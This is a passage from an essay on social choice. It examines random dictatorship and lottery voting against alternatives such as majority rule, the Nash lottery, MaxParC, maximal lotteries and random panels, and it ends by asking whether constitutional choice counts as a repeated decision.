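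| Improved random dictatorship | 1/3 worst, 1/3 second worst, 1/3 best | 2 | −331 |
| One veto each, then a draw | 1/3 each for second, third and fourth worst | 2 | 2 |

All of these guarantees are maximal except that of ordinary random dictatorship, so choosing among them means deciding which risks matter most. They are worth about the same to this voter if the worst option is merely disappointing, but only the vetoes protect her if it is a catastrophe. Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider vetoes reasonable for choosing an expensive infrastructure project or filling a position for life, and random dictators reasonable for dividing time between several public decisions, as when two Roman consuls alternated.

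Vetoes can't protect every voter when there are at least as many people as options, because together the voters could veto everything. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that in such groups the only maximal guarantee is the one given by a blind draw with equal chances for every option. The proof uses preferences arranged in a circle. With four people and four options, each option can be one person's best and another's worst. Any rule that promised everyone more than a one-in-four chance of their best option would then need probabilities that add up to more than 1.

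In the sea wall vote, the blind draw is a coin toss, which guarantees every voter a 50 percent chance of getting their way, whatever the others do. Random dictatorship guarantees each voter only one chance in 10,000. But the coin toss would give 100 hill dwellers an even chance of flooding 9,900 people. A rule that best protects a voter when everyone else opposes them can be disastrous when nearly everyone agrees. Bogomolnaia and colleagues say their approach suits small committees and direct bargaining, but "emphatically not" political elections.

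### Equal risks and shared disasters

Everyone by the shore has the same 1 percent chance of losing their home, so nobody there can complain of bearing more risk than a neighbour. But equal risks can lead to very different disasters. Suppose two people each face a 50 percent risk of death:

| Arrangement | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both die or neither does | 50% | 0% | 50% |
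| Their risks are independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Exactly one dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The expected number of deaths is one in every case. A person who looks only at individual chances has no reason to prefer one arrangement to another. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring a narrower spread of deaths when the expected number is the same. A catastrophe-averse person therefore prefers exactly one death and likes "both or neither" least.

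Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for spreading risk equally. Suppose either Ann dies for certain and Ben is safe, or each faces an independent 50 percent risk of death. Someone who wants equal risks chooses the second option. This replaces one certain death with a 25 percent chance of no deaths, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. If only the number of deaths matters to her, the 50 percent chance of one death doesn't affect the comparison. She must therefore also prefer an even chance of no deaths or two to one certain death, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

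The argument assumes that only the number of deaths matters. The authorities could toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben dies, which would give them equal risks without any chance of two deaths. Someone who counts only deaths must think this no better than choosing Ann outright, but many people would disagree, as Diamond did about the indivisible good. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, later treated the fairness of the process separately from the fairness of the resulting deaths. The conflict remains when no such coin toss is possible and the only way to equalize risks is to make several deaths at once more likely.

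A lottery over a public policy works like "both or neither", since either all 9,900 shore dwellers lose their homes or none of them do. If each home instead faced its own independent 1 percent risk, the town would lose 99 homes, give or take ten. If the town drew lots to demolish exactly 99, each household would again have a 1 percent risk. The town could probably rehouse 99 families, but it could hardly rehouse almost all its residents. A single draw over a policy that affects everyone is therefore the most catastrophic way to distribute a given set of individual risks, and proportional chances do not prevent this.

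Surveys do not show a general dislike of such correlated losses. Rheinberger and Treich report that in Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), 100 of 118 people would have sacrificed one unidentified person in a group of 100 to save the other 99, rather than expose each member to an independent 1 percent risk of death. The independent risks had the same expected number of deaths but a 26 percent chance of two or more. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, however, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

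Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the research and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In a study of the London Underground, 67 percent of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. But most of the studies they reviewed concerned fewer than 1,000 people, and all the choices about lives were hypothetical, so the studies are weak evidence about disasters that could destroy a whole community.

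Some of the answers also seem to reflect a concern for fairness more than an acceptance of catastrophe. In *Equity in Social Risk*, Keller and Sarin (1988) asked 53 people how to distribute a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10 percent risk of death. Giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5 percent risk and the southerners with 15 percent. All but one person chose equal doses. This choice counts as accepting catastrophe because it widens the spread of deaths, but it raises the standard deviation only from 2.96 deaths to 3. A preference for equal treatment is a much more likely explanation, and Keller and Sarin concluded that both the fairness of the risks and the fairness of the deaths affect people's judgments.

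Whether people should share the same fate also depends on what the survivors would lose. Rheinberger and Treich note that the American president and vice president don't travel together, so that one accident can't kill both. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family that must fly when one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Schelling thought the family should take the same plane, because each member's risk is the same either way and nobody is likely to be left bereaved. A town at risk of losing all its homes at once is more like the government, because it needs some unharmed households to help the rest.

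### Athens and Florence

Elster says that the Athenians drew lots for all officials and council members except the generals and a few magistrates, whom they elected directly because these posts required special qualifications. They assumed that virtually everyone was competent to do the rest of the governing.

The Athenians did not choose their generals by lot, which Elster explains by the skill the job required. The stakes were also high, since a bad general could lose a war, so this case alone can't show whether the Athenians avoided lotteries because of the stakes. Their use of lots to choose jurors, who could condemn a defendant to death, suggests that they did not object to chance in serious matters as such. But a large jury averages out the luck of the draw in a way that a single general can't.

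The Athenians were also drawing people for offices rather than ballots to choose a policy. An official selected by lot may not want anything extreme, whereas a ballot drawn under random dictatorship puts its option into effect. Elster knows of no regime that has chosen its laws by lot. Athens therefore shows that a society committed to lotteries could still see reasons to exempt some posts, but it is not direct evidence about random dictatorship.

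Fourteenth-century Florence took precautions when it chose officials by drawing names from bags. A candidate's name went into a bag only if two thirds of a committee of 144 approved him, and officials served for only two months. The system reduced fighting over elections, but Leonardo Bruni, writing in the early fifteenth century, complained that it put many "unworthy persons" in office. He thought people examined candidates less carefully when the candidates might serve only at some uncertain time in the future.

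Filtering the candidates in a lottery gives power to whoever does the filtering, as the Florentine committee also shows. The existing government appointed most of the committee's members. Later, the city drew nearly half of the government from separate bags that the oligarchy had filled with names it chose. Even if the draw was perfectly random, the people who filled the bags controlled much of the result.

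### Safeguards against extreme minorities

Saunders acknowledges that lottery voting could give racists or neofascists a chance of winning. He proposes to rely on courts, a minimum level of support and more responsible voting. These safeguards differ in how well they work against large factions and how much fairness they give up.

Courts could strike down policies that violate basic rights, as they already do under majority rule. Saunders argues that the Ku Klux Klan's policies are unjust and should not become law, whether a minority or a majority supports them. Striking down a policy takes away its supporters' chance of getting it, which he describes as giving up some democracy for the sake of justice. They would lose least if the court removed the policy before the vote, because they could then vote for another option and still have their ballots in the draw.

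But a policy can be disastrous without being unjust. A court might rule that removing the sea wall would violate the rights of people whose homes would flood. It would find it harder to block a cheaper replacement that most engineers consider too low. Saunders might reply that the height of the wall is a question of fact and that lottery voting is meant for conflicts of interest. Many votes involve both, however, and the hill dwellers could sincerely believe that a low wall is safe.

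His suggested threshold would exclude any option with less than about 10 percent support. He compares it to the 5 to 10 percent of votes that many countries with proportional representation require before a party wins any seats. This would eliminate the hill dwellers' 1 percent chance, but harmless minorities would lose their chances too. Suppose four options have 70, 15, 8 and 7 percent of the votes. The threshold removes the last two, leaving 15 percent of the voters with no chance of winning. Their ballots no longer count equally, although on Saunders's account even a single draw was fair because ballots counted equally.

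The threshold also gives some voters a reason to vote dishonestly. A supporter of the 8 percent option who expects it to fall short does better to vote for a tolerable option with more support. If the 8 percent option rose to 10 percent by taking two points from the largest option, its chance of winning would jump from zero to nearly 11 percent, which gives factions a reason to trade votes near the threshold.

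If the dangerous faction is the one with 15 percent, the threshold raises its chance of winning to about 18 percent, because removing the two smaller options leaves it with 15 of the remaining 85 percent. A threshold of 20 percent would exclude it, but a threshold of 30 percent would also exclude the aesthetes, the persistent minority whose treatment under majority rule led Saunders to propose the lottery. At 50 percent, only a majority could win. Any threshold that excludes a dangerous minority also excludes a neglected one of the same size.

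Hoping that people will vote more responsibly under a lottery doesn't make it less fair, because the rule stays the same. Saunders points out that many people cast protest votes for extremists they are confident won't win. He cites a Palestinian voter who backed Hamas to shock the Fatah party and said he wouldn't have done so if he had expected Hamas to win. Under lottery voting, any protest vote might decide the outcome. But Saunders also expects support for many existing minority options to grow once a vote for them is no longer wasted, and this would apply to sincere extremists as well. He admits that the overall effect is hard to predict.

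Saunders credits Clare Chambers with the objection that lotteries encourage extreme demands. Parties have to look for broad support under majority rule, but a group has little reason to accept half of what it wants if a lottery gives it a chance of getting everything. Saunders replies that everyone might think harder about the losers, since anyone could lose, and that public voting would force people to defend unreasonable demands openly. It would also let groups check that others had kept their side of a compromise. However, public voting would expose members of a persistent minority to pressure from the majority.

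The table compares the safeguards against dangerous factions of different sizes. It is based on the illustrative assumptions that courts stop 19 out of 20 dangerous policies and that more responsible voting halves a faction's support.

| Safeguard | Chance for a 1% faction | Chance for a 15% faction | Who loses a chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 15% | Nobody |
| Courts | 0.05% | 0.75% | Supporters of policies the courts reject |
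| 10% threshold | 0% | 15% or more | Supporters of every small option |
| More responsible voting | 0.5% | 7.5% | Nobody |

The safeguards can do more together than any of them can alone. If responsible voting halved the 15 percent faction to 7.5 percent, the threshold would then exclude it. A faction that started with 25 percent would still have 12.5 percent and pass the threshold, so only the courts could stop it. Even the small chances in the table matter when the stakes are large enough. If the hill dwellers had a 0.05 percent chance of removing the wall, the town's expected loss would still be about $5 million.

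Saunders could also refuse to use lottery voting for the sea wall, since he thinks it is for cases where no option is objectively terrible. He allows that experts or small deliberative bodies might be better at making decisions that affect important rights. But someone must then decide before the draw which options are terrible. If the town settled that question by lottery too, the hill dwellers would have a 1 percent chance of ruling that removing the wall is acceptable.

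## Other rules for a single decision

A town that refuses to hold a lottery still has to decide what to do with its sea wall. The lottery's faults are a reason to reject it only if another rule would do better. The usual alternative is majority rule.

### Majority rule depends on repetition too

In a single vote that splits 75 to 25, majority rule gives B's supporters no chance. Its defenders usually reply that the losers of one vote can expect to win others. The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined five passengers in a railway compartment who disagree about smoking and settle it by a vote. If a passenger knows nothing about the others and thinks each is as likely to agree with her as not, her chance of getting her way works out to 69 percent under majority rule and 60 percent under random dictatorship.

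This way of judging rules goes back to Rae, who asked in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* how many members of a community must agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. He chose a simple majority, because people who can't foresee which questions will come up should then expect to be on the losing side least often. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Straffin (1977) found in *Majority rule and general decision rules* that majority rule also makes a group's decisions as responsive as possible, on average, to its members' preferences, and that it is the only rule that does so when the group has an odd number of members.

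These results are about averages. If the passengers' opinions on each question are independent, our passenger can expect to win about 69 of 100 majority votes, give or take five. In a single vote she either wins or loses, as she would under a lottery. If a lottery is unfair because its results even out only over many decisions, majority rule has the same fault. Repetition evens out the results of majority rule only if people change sides from one vote to the next, whereas it can even out the results of a lottery even between permanent factions.

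Rae's argument favours majority rule in a single vote for someone who doesn't yet know which side she is on. But B's supporters do know, and the argument also ignores how much people care. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) compares rules that treat all voters alike and never reward a dishonest vote. Majority rule often gives everyone the highest expected utility, but in some cases where voters' preferences are correlated, another of these rules is better for all of them. Suppose that whenever the passengers split four to one, each of the four would gain 1 from getting their way and the fifth would gain 10. Majority rule then produces a total benefit of 4, and the lottery produces 5.2 on average.

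Other familiar voting methods don't help a small minority either. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) measures a group's power by the chance of winning it can guarantee its chosen option. Under approval voting, instant-runoff voting and most other methods without a lottery, any group with more than half the votes can make its option certain to win. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, raises that threshold to two thirds, but a quarter of the voters still can't guarantee their option any chance of winning.

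### Compromises that nobody ranks first

Ecoffet and Lehman give an extreme example of a compromise that random dictatorship ignores. Two moral theories score three actions open to a machine:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Theory 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

Action 2 scores 99 under both theories, but it is not the best action under either, so random dictatorship never selects it. If the designers think the theories equally likely, the expected score under each is only 50. Over 1,000 such choices, the average under each theory would still be about 50. Always following the more probable theory also excludes action 2. With credences of 51 and 49 percent, the machine would always take action 3, which scores 100 under the more probable theory and 0 under the other.

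Ecoffet and Lehman propose variance voting, a method without a lottery. It rescales the scores so that all theories' scores have the same average and spread, weights them by the credence in each theory, and picks the action with the highest total. In this example, that is action 2, the compromise, unless the credence in one theory is above 99 percent.

The method works for theories because designers can calculate what a theory recommends, but people can exaggerate their preferences. If the rows of the table represented factions with 55 and 45 percent of the voters, the larger faction could give action 2 a score of 0, and action 3 would win. A rule for people has to make compromise worthwhile even for voters willing to mislead.

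### The Nash lottery

Heitzig and colleagues describe two methods meant to do this. Both let each faction keep its proportional chance if it insists, but allow factions to give up their chances in return for a compromise. Their test case has three factions with different favourites, X1, X2 and X3, a partial compromise Y that suits two of them, and a full compromise Z that suits all three. The faction sizes and ratings below are illustrative:

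| Option | Faction 1 (55%) | Faction 2 (20%) | Faction 3 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Y | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Z | 85 | 85 | 85 |

If the group chose the option with the highest average rating, honest voters would elect Z. But faction 1 could rate everything except X1 at 0. X1 would then win with an average of 55, against 38 for Z.

The Nash lottery takes its name from the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Voters rate the options, and the method chooses the winning probabilities that maximize

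Σᵢ ln(Σₓ rᵢₓpₓ)

where rᵢₓ is voter i's rating of option x and pₓ is the probability that x wins. The inner sum is the average rating that the voter can expect from the lottery. The method takes its logarithm and adds up the results for all voters. With a logarithm, raising someone from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising someone else from 40 to 80, and leaving anyone at 0 makes the total minus infinity. The method therefore never leaves a faction with nothing.

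In the vote between A and B, where each side rates its own option at 100 and the other at 0, the Nash lottery maximizes 75 ln p + 25 ln(1 − p), apart from a constant, where p is A's probability. This is greatest when 75/p = 25/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. When there is no compromise option, the Nash lottery gives the same chances as random dictatorship. Heitzig and colleagues proved that no function other than the logarithm would keep the factions' power proportional.

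Compromise options change the result. If Y is available but Z isn't, Y wins with 75 percent probability and X3 with 25 percent. Faction 1's expected rating rises from 55 to 67.5 and faction 2's from 20 to 67.5, while faction 3's stays at 25. If Z is available, it wins for certain, and everyone's rating is 85.

But honest ratings leave this agreement open to abuse. If faction 1 alone hides its liking for Z, the lottery gives X1 a 55 percent chance and Z a 45 percent chance. That raises faction 1's expected rating to 93 and cuts the others' to 38. The other factions can protect themselves by rating Z at only 20 and 25, their shares of the vote. If faction 1 then refuses to support Z, the result is the ordinary proportional lottery, and faction 1's expected rating falls to 55. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that the compromise is stable when all the factions rate it this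 way.

The Nash lottery also has practical drawbacks. Counting the votes takes numerical optimization, and there seems to be no known way to do it by hand. Raising one option's rating can help a different option. In an example with two voters, one voter raises her rating of an option from 50 to 100, and a rival option that she rates at 0 goes from no chance of winning to an even chance.

### MaxParC

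Their other method, MaxParC, short for Maximal Partial Consensus, treats ratings as conditional promises. It works as follows:

1. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means "I approve this option if fewer than 30 percent of voters don't".
2. For each option, the counters sort the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest. They look for the first ballot whose rating exceeds the percentage of ballots before it. That ballot and all the later ones approve the option.
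3. The counters draw one ballot at random. Of the options that this ballot approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

The conditions prevent free riding. Suppose voters simply approved or disapproved of each option, and everyone approved Z. Faction 2 could withdraw its approval while everyone else's votes still went to Z. Its expected rating would rise from 85 to 88, because it would have a 20 percent chance of X2 and an 80 percent chance of Z. The other factions could do the same, and the agreement would collapse.

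Under MaxParC, voters can instead give Z a rating just above 0, promising to approve it only if nobody refuses. If faction 2 then withdraws, everyone else's approval lapses too, and faction 2 has only a 20 percent chance of X2. Heitzig and colleagues proved that in situations like this one, no faction or alliance can gain by breaking the agreement. If only Y is available, factions 1 and 2 can rate it just above 25, so that faction 3's refusal doesn't cancel their promises.

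A voter who rates one option at 100 and the rest at 0 keeps an ordinary ticket in the draw. This guarantees proportional chances, but in a town of 10,000 people, a single refusal cancels promises that depended on unanimity. If everyone else had rated the compromise at 2, it would survive up to 199 refusals, but a few people could then exploit the others by refusing, since the compromise would still go ahead. The 100 hill dwellers would also keep their 1 percent chance of removing the sea wall unless somebody found a compromise they liked.

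### Simulated and real voters

Heitzig and Simmons tested these methods on over 2.5 million simulated decisions, and on almost 3 million in the later journal article. They generated voters' preferences from several models. In one the preferences were completely random, in another the voters formed blocs, and in others voters preferred options close to them in a space of possible policies. Some simulated voters were honest, some were lazy, and some coordinated their votes. Satisfaction ran from 0 percent for a voter's least preferred option to 100 percent for their favourite.

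| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | 67% |
| A simple Condorcet method (based on contests between pairs of options) | 61% |
| Nash lottery and MaxParC | 61% |
| Random ballot | 57% |

Measured by Shannon entropy, MaxParC's results were about 60 percent as random as random ballot's in the original simulations and 56 percent as random in the journal version. The Nash lottery's figure in the journal version was 77 percent. But MaxParC made one option certain to win in only about 19 percent of the decisions, and the Nash lottery did so in about 11 percent. A group that uses MaxParC once to avoid chance will therefore probably still face a lottery, although MaxParC's most likely winner had a probability of 69 percent on average.

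The simulated voters followed programmed rules, and their preferences were fixed before the vote, so nobody could persuade anyone. The results also depended heavily on the choice of model. When the model placed policies in a space, a central option often satisfied most people better than any lottery could, which favoured majority rule. Every voter's worst option scored 0 percent for satisfaction, whether it was a disappointing restaurant or a flooded home. The simulations therefore offer little guidance for a single decision with enormous stakes.

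They also ran an online experiment with 616 people, who voted in groups of five on how to divide small sums of money. After eight rounds of plurality voting and eight of MaxParC, participants chose a method for the last two rounds. Only 32 percent chose MaxParC, although 68 percent agreed that it was fair. Average earnings were almost the same, at 36.3 points a round under plurality voting and 35.5 under MaxParC.

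People who were more often in the majority were much more likely to choose plurality voting. Risk-averse people were less likely to choose it, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The experiment suggests that majorities will resist giving up their advantage. But groups changed from round to round, computer players filled empty places in about half the rounds, and a point was worth one cent, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a single draw over something important.

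### Maximal lotteries

Some rules use chance only when majority preferences conflict. One majority may prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. Whatever the group then chooses, most voters would prefer another option. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other lottery is more popular. If one option is drawn from it and another from any rival lottery, a randomly chosen voter has at most an even chance of preferring the rival's option.

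Suppose 25 voters rank the options a > b > c, 40 rank them b > c > a, and 35 rank them c > a > b. Then a beats b by 20 votes, b beats c by 30, and c beats a by 50. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 30 percent, b 50 percent and c 20 percent. Random dictatorship would give them 25, 40 and 35 percent.

When one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most real political elections have such an option, so maximal lotteries would seldom need chance, while random dictatorship nearly always does. They proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency conditions. First, if two separate groups would each accept the same lottery, they must still accept it when they merge. Second, adding near-copies of one option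 must not change the chances of the others, and the copies must divide their probability in the same proportions as if the group had voted on them alone.

This is an improvement for someone who dislikes gambling on a single decision, but for a minority it is no better than majority rule. With two options, a maximal lottery is majority rule, so B's 25 supporters have no chance. In the example with three factions, faction 1 has 55 percent of the voters, so X1 is certain to win and Z loses.

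Ye (2026) combined maximal lotteries with vetoes in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*. A fair coin flip selects either a maximal lottery or a "veto lottery", in which each option starts with a score equal to its share of first choices. Every voter then steadily lowers the score of their least favourite option among those still above zero. An option's chance of winning is proportional to its average score during the process. In the vote between A and B, B's score starts at 25 and reaches zero a third of the way through, so B has an 8.3 percent chance in the veto lottery. The maximal lottery always selects A, so B's overall chance is half that, or 4.2 percent.

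Ye proved that this rule's distortion, the worst-case ratio of social costs, is 2.5, compared with 3 for random dictatorship and 2.753 for the best earlier rule. Because its distortion is below 3, voters must sometimes be able to gain by casting a dishonest ballot. The guarantee doesn't cover the sea wall, but the rule still reduces the hill dwellers' chance from 1 percent to 0.005 percent and the town's expected loss from $99 million to about $500,000.

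### Requiring more than a majority

Groups often protect minorities in important decisions by requiring two thirds, three quarters or everyone to agree. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that as the required share of votes rises, people lose less from decisions that go against them but spend more time and effort reaching agreement. A rational person would choose the rule that minimizes the total of these losses and efforts. This seems to favour a demanding rule for a single high-stakes decision, because the possible losses are large and the group has to bargain only once.

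But such a rule protects only the people who want things to stay as they are. If a change needs four fifths of the votes, a quarter of the voters can block it. If the same quarter wants the change, they have no chance of getting it, just as under majority rule. In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List contrast these rules with symmetrical ones, under which either side needs the larger majority to win. A symmetrical rule doesn't favour the status quo, but it often gives no verdict, and someone must then settle the question another way.

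A voting rule that favours one option makes sense when only the other option is irreversible. A town could require four fifths of the votes to build on a wood but not to keep it. The argument is weaker when a town is deciding what to do about a crumbling sea wall, because doing nothing also has permanent consequences.

A unanimity rule also needs a fallback for when people fail to agree. Heitzig and colleagues point out that if the fallback is the status quo, its supporters can block a decision forever, and if it is majority rule, the majority can simply wait for the fallback. They describe a method that uses a lottery as the fallback. Each voter names a proposed consensus and a favourite. If everyone proposes the same consensus, it wins, and otherwise the group draws one of the favourites at random. In the example of the three actions, two equally large factions would both prefer a certain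 99 to an even chance of 100 or 0, so neither would gain by holding out. In a large electorate, though, a single refusal would still trigger the lottery.

### Dividing the stake or paying the losers

The group can avoid a lottery if it can divide what is at stake. Brandl and colleagues note that the probabilities in a lottery can also stand for shares of time or money. Heitzig and colleagues suggest using the Nash lottery or MaxParC to share out a budget or seats in a parliament, which would give a proportional result from one large decision without relying on chance. They think this would make better use of compromises than existing methods do.

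Division is less attractive when the parts are worth less than the whole. Suppose splitting the city's $100 million budget wastes some of the money, and both factions dislike risk as before. The smaller faction values its chance of the whole budget at a certain $6.25 million, so it would prefer the lottery only if division wasted more than three quarters of its $25 million share. The larger faction values its chance at a certain $56.25 million, so it would prefer the lottery if division wasted more than a quarter of its $75 million share. The factions may therefore disagree about dividing the budget, even if they dislike risk equally.

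When the group can't divide the decision, it may be able to compensate the losers. Keeping the sea wall costs the hill dwellers $100,000 in lost views. The 9,900 shore dwellers could cover that loss for about $10 each, far less than their expected loss of $10,000 each under the lottery.

A right to a lottery would also let a minority sell its chance of winning. Suppose each voter in the 75 to 25 vote would gain $1,000 from winning and nobody minds risk. Each B supporter would give up their chance for anything above $250. A's supporters would together gain $18,750 from turning their 75 percent chance into a certainty, so they could pay each B supporter up to $750. Any price between $250 and $750 would leave both sides better off than the lottery. Under majority rule, A's supporters would have no financial reason to pay anything.

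Compensation works badly when people can exaggerate their losses or when money can't make up for them, as with a religious objection. When the decision is irreversible, the winners may also be tempted not to pay once they have what they want, and the losers will have no later vote in which to punish them. The group should therefore collect the money before it acts.

### Drawing a panel

A group can also draw several people and let them decide by majority. Heitzig and colleagues mention a variant called "first to get two", in which the group draws ballots until one option has two votes. With two options, this gives each side the same chance of winning as a majority vote by a randomly drawn panel of three.

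The table shows a minority's chance of winning a single decision between two options, assuming that panel members vote with their factions and that the electorate is large.

| Rule | Minority of 1% | Minority of 25% | Minority of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule or maximal lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 1% | 25% | 45% |
| Panel of three | 0.03% | 16% | 43% |
| Panel of 11 | practically 0 | 3.4% | 37% |
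| Ye's mixed rule | 0.005% | 4.2% | 18% |

Panels give large minorities a substantial chance of winning and tiny ones almost none. With a panel of 11, the hill dwellers would control the decision about once in two billion draws, and the town's expected loss would fall to about $4. More voters also get their way on average. When the vote splits 75 to 25, 73 voters in 100 do so with a panel of 11, compared with 62.5 under random dictatorship.

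However, a persistent minority such as the aesthetes loses most of its chance of winning, as it would in a small legislature. Still, 96 percent of 11-member panels would include at least one aesthete, who could argue with the other members before the vote.

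## Whether choosing a constitution is a repeated decision

Before a group can use any of these rules, it has to choose one. This is a foundational choice, one that sets the values or rules under which people will make later choices. Choosing a country's constitution is the most familiar example. Many countries have had several constitutions, so the wins and losses from a lottery over constitutions might seem likely to even out in the long run, as they would in a lottery over street cleaning.

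### Four tests

Fairness needs repetition only where it calls for proportional shares, and four tests show whether a series of decisions can produce them:

1. The group reopens the choice in practice. Only draws that take place reduce the spread of a faction's share.
2. Past losers can still win. If the first winner bans its opponents, later votes only confirm its victory.
3. The new decision reflects current opinion and not the earlier result. Pólya's urn fails this test because early luck carries over into every later draw. Results that favour past losers do no harm, as with the pack of four cards.
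4. No single round carries most of the stakes. Extra rounds hardly help if one outweighs the rest.

A series that passes all four tests still needs enough rounds.

### Buchanan and Tullock's agreement on rules

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked how people with opposed interests could agree on a rule for settling their disputes. Their answer, in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, relies on uncertainty. A person choosing a rule can't predict which side she will be on in the long series of later votes, so she assumes she will sometimes win and sometimes lose. Self-interest then leads her to pick a rule that works well for someone whose position on each vote is more or less random. Buchanan and Tullock compare her to a player discussing the rules of a game before it starts, when nobody knows which rule will help them in a particular round.

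Someone who holds out for a partisan rule does better only if she can foresee which issues will come up and how they will turn out, her gains on those issues exceed her losses on all the others, and everyone else accepts the rule. Buchanan and Tullock assume that the choice of a rule must be unanimous, because any other requirement would need a rule to establish it, that rule would need another, and so on without end.

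The argument depends on there being many later votes. Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, explains that each person expects a series of separate choices, so she can weigh her gains when she is on the winning side against her losses when she isn't. Everyone may therefore agree to a rule that doesn't require unanimity. A third chapter, *The Structure of the Models*, describes what can happen when there is only one vote. Five people must divide a single lot of manna by majority vote, and the first three to form a coalition take it all, even if the other two value it more. If other votes were coming, those two could offer their support on a later issue in return for a share.

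These later votes are repeated decisions, but the group chooses the rule only once. If everyone agrees on the rule, nobody loses, so the choice is fair without being repeated. The group would need a lottery over rules only if its members disagreed.

Suppose a persistent minority with a quarter of the voters wants lottery voting and the majority wants majority rule. They draw one ballot to choose between the two for the next 100 votes. The minority has a 25 percent chance of getting lottery voting, under which it would expect to win 25 votes. Otherwise it gets majority rule and wins none. Overall, it can expect 6.25 wins, a quarter of its proportional share, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first draw.

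Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance where a society is sharply split into lasting groups and one of them is clearly dominant, because that group would have no economic reason to accept equal standing. They add that the argument applies again if there is some movement between groups. But members of a persistent minority can't expect to join the majority, so unanimous agreement is least likely in the societies for which Saunders recommends lotteries.

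### How long constitutions last

A faction would have several chances if its country adopted several constitutions within one lifetime. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) set out to record every constitution adopted between 1789 and 2006 by an independent state other than the United Kingdom. They measured each constitution's lifespan from its adoption until it was replaced or formally suspended by the government. Of 792 constitutions, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force. Because those 192 could last for more years, they used survival analysis, a statistical method that can estimate lifespans even when some have not yet ended.

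The average lifespan was 17 years. About 7 percent of constitutions lasted less than two years, half had ended by 18 years, and roughly a fifth to a quarter lasted fifty years. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974 after 165 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

The table shows the regional averages converted into rounds, on the assumption that a country draws a ballot for each new constitution, the draws are independent and a person lives for 70 years.

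| Region | Average lifespan | Constitutions in 70 years, rounded | Chance that a quarter-sized faction wins none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10.2 years | 7 | 13% |
| Latin America | 12.4 years | 6 | 18% |
| Asia | 19 years | 4 | 32% |
| Western Europe | 32 years | 2 | 56% |

The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada, which had lasted an average of 43 years. So people in many of the richest and most stable countries may live their whole lives under one constitution.

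The rounds are also unequal. If four constitutions last 2, 3, 5 and 60 years, and each year matters equally, the 60-year constitution accounts for 86 percent of the stakes, and the effective number of decisions is only about 1.3. The series therefore fails the fourth test, even though the country has changed its constitution three times.

A constitution that survives its early decades also seems less likely to be replaced afterwards, though estimates of the timing differ. In the 2007 data, the risk of replacement peaked at around ages ten and thirty-five, and constitutions didn't become noticeably more secure until they were almost fifty years old. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins, 2009) reported a single peak at age fifteen in the data for the book, followed by a steady decline.

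### Who reopens them

Frequent replacement doesn't always give past losers another chance. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, yet Elkins and colleagues describe its rule over that time as consistently authoritarian. The country easily passes the first test, but factions shut out of power gain little from that.

Rulers often replace constitutions to keep the power they have already won. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and introduced another that gave him more power. In 2007, Burma's military government was preparing a constitution with authors it had picked itself, leaving out the opposition party that had won 80 percent of the seats at the last election.

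Other replacements follow a real change in who holds power. About half of all new constitutions came into force within three years of a shift toward or away from democracy. Even then, a past loser has a new chance only if those now in power let it take part.

### Amendment and inheritance

Lifespan can also be misleading because people may change a constitution without replacing it. Elkins and colleagues call a change an amendment if it follows the existing constitution's own procedure and a replacement if it doesn't. By this definition, South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times through amendments, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution.

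Ease of amendment greatly affects how long a constitution lasts. In their model, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 percent for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Negretto similarly argues in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* that Latin American countries tend to replace constitutions when crises are frequent or when politicians can't adapt them through amendments or court rulings. A long-lived constitution may therefore be one that people often reopen, while a short-lived one may have been replaced because it was too rigid to change any other way.

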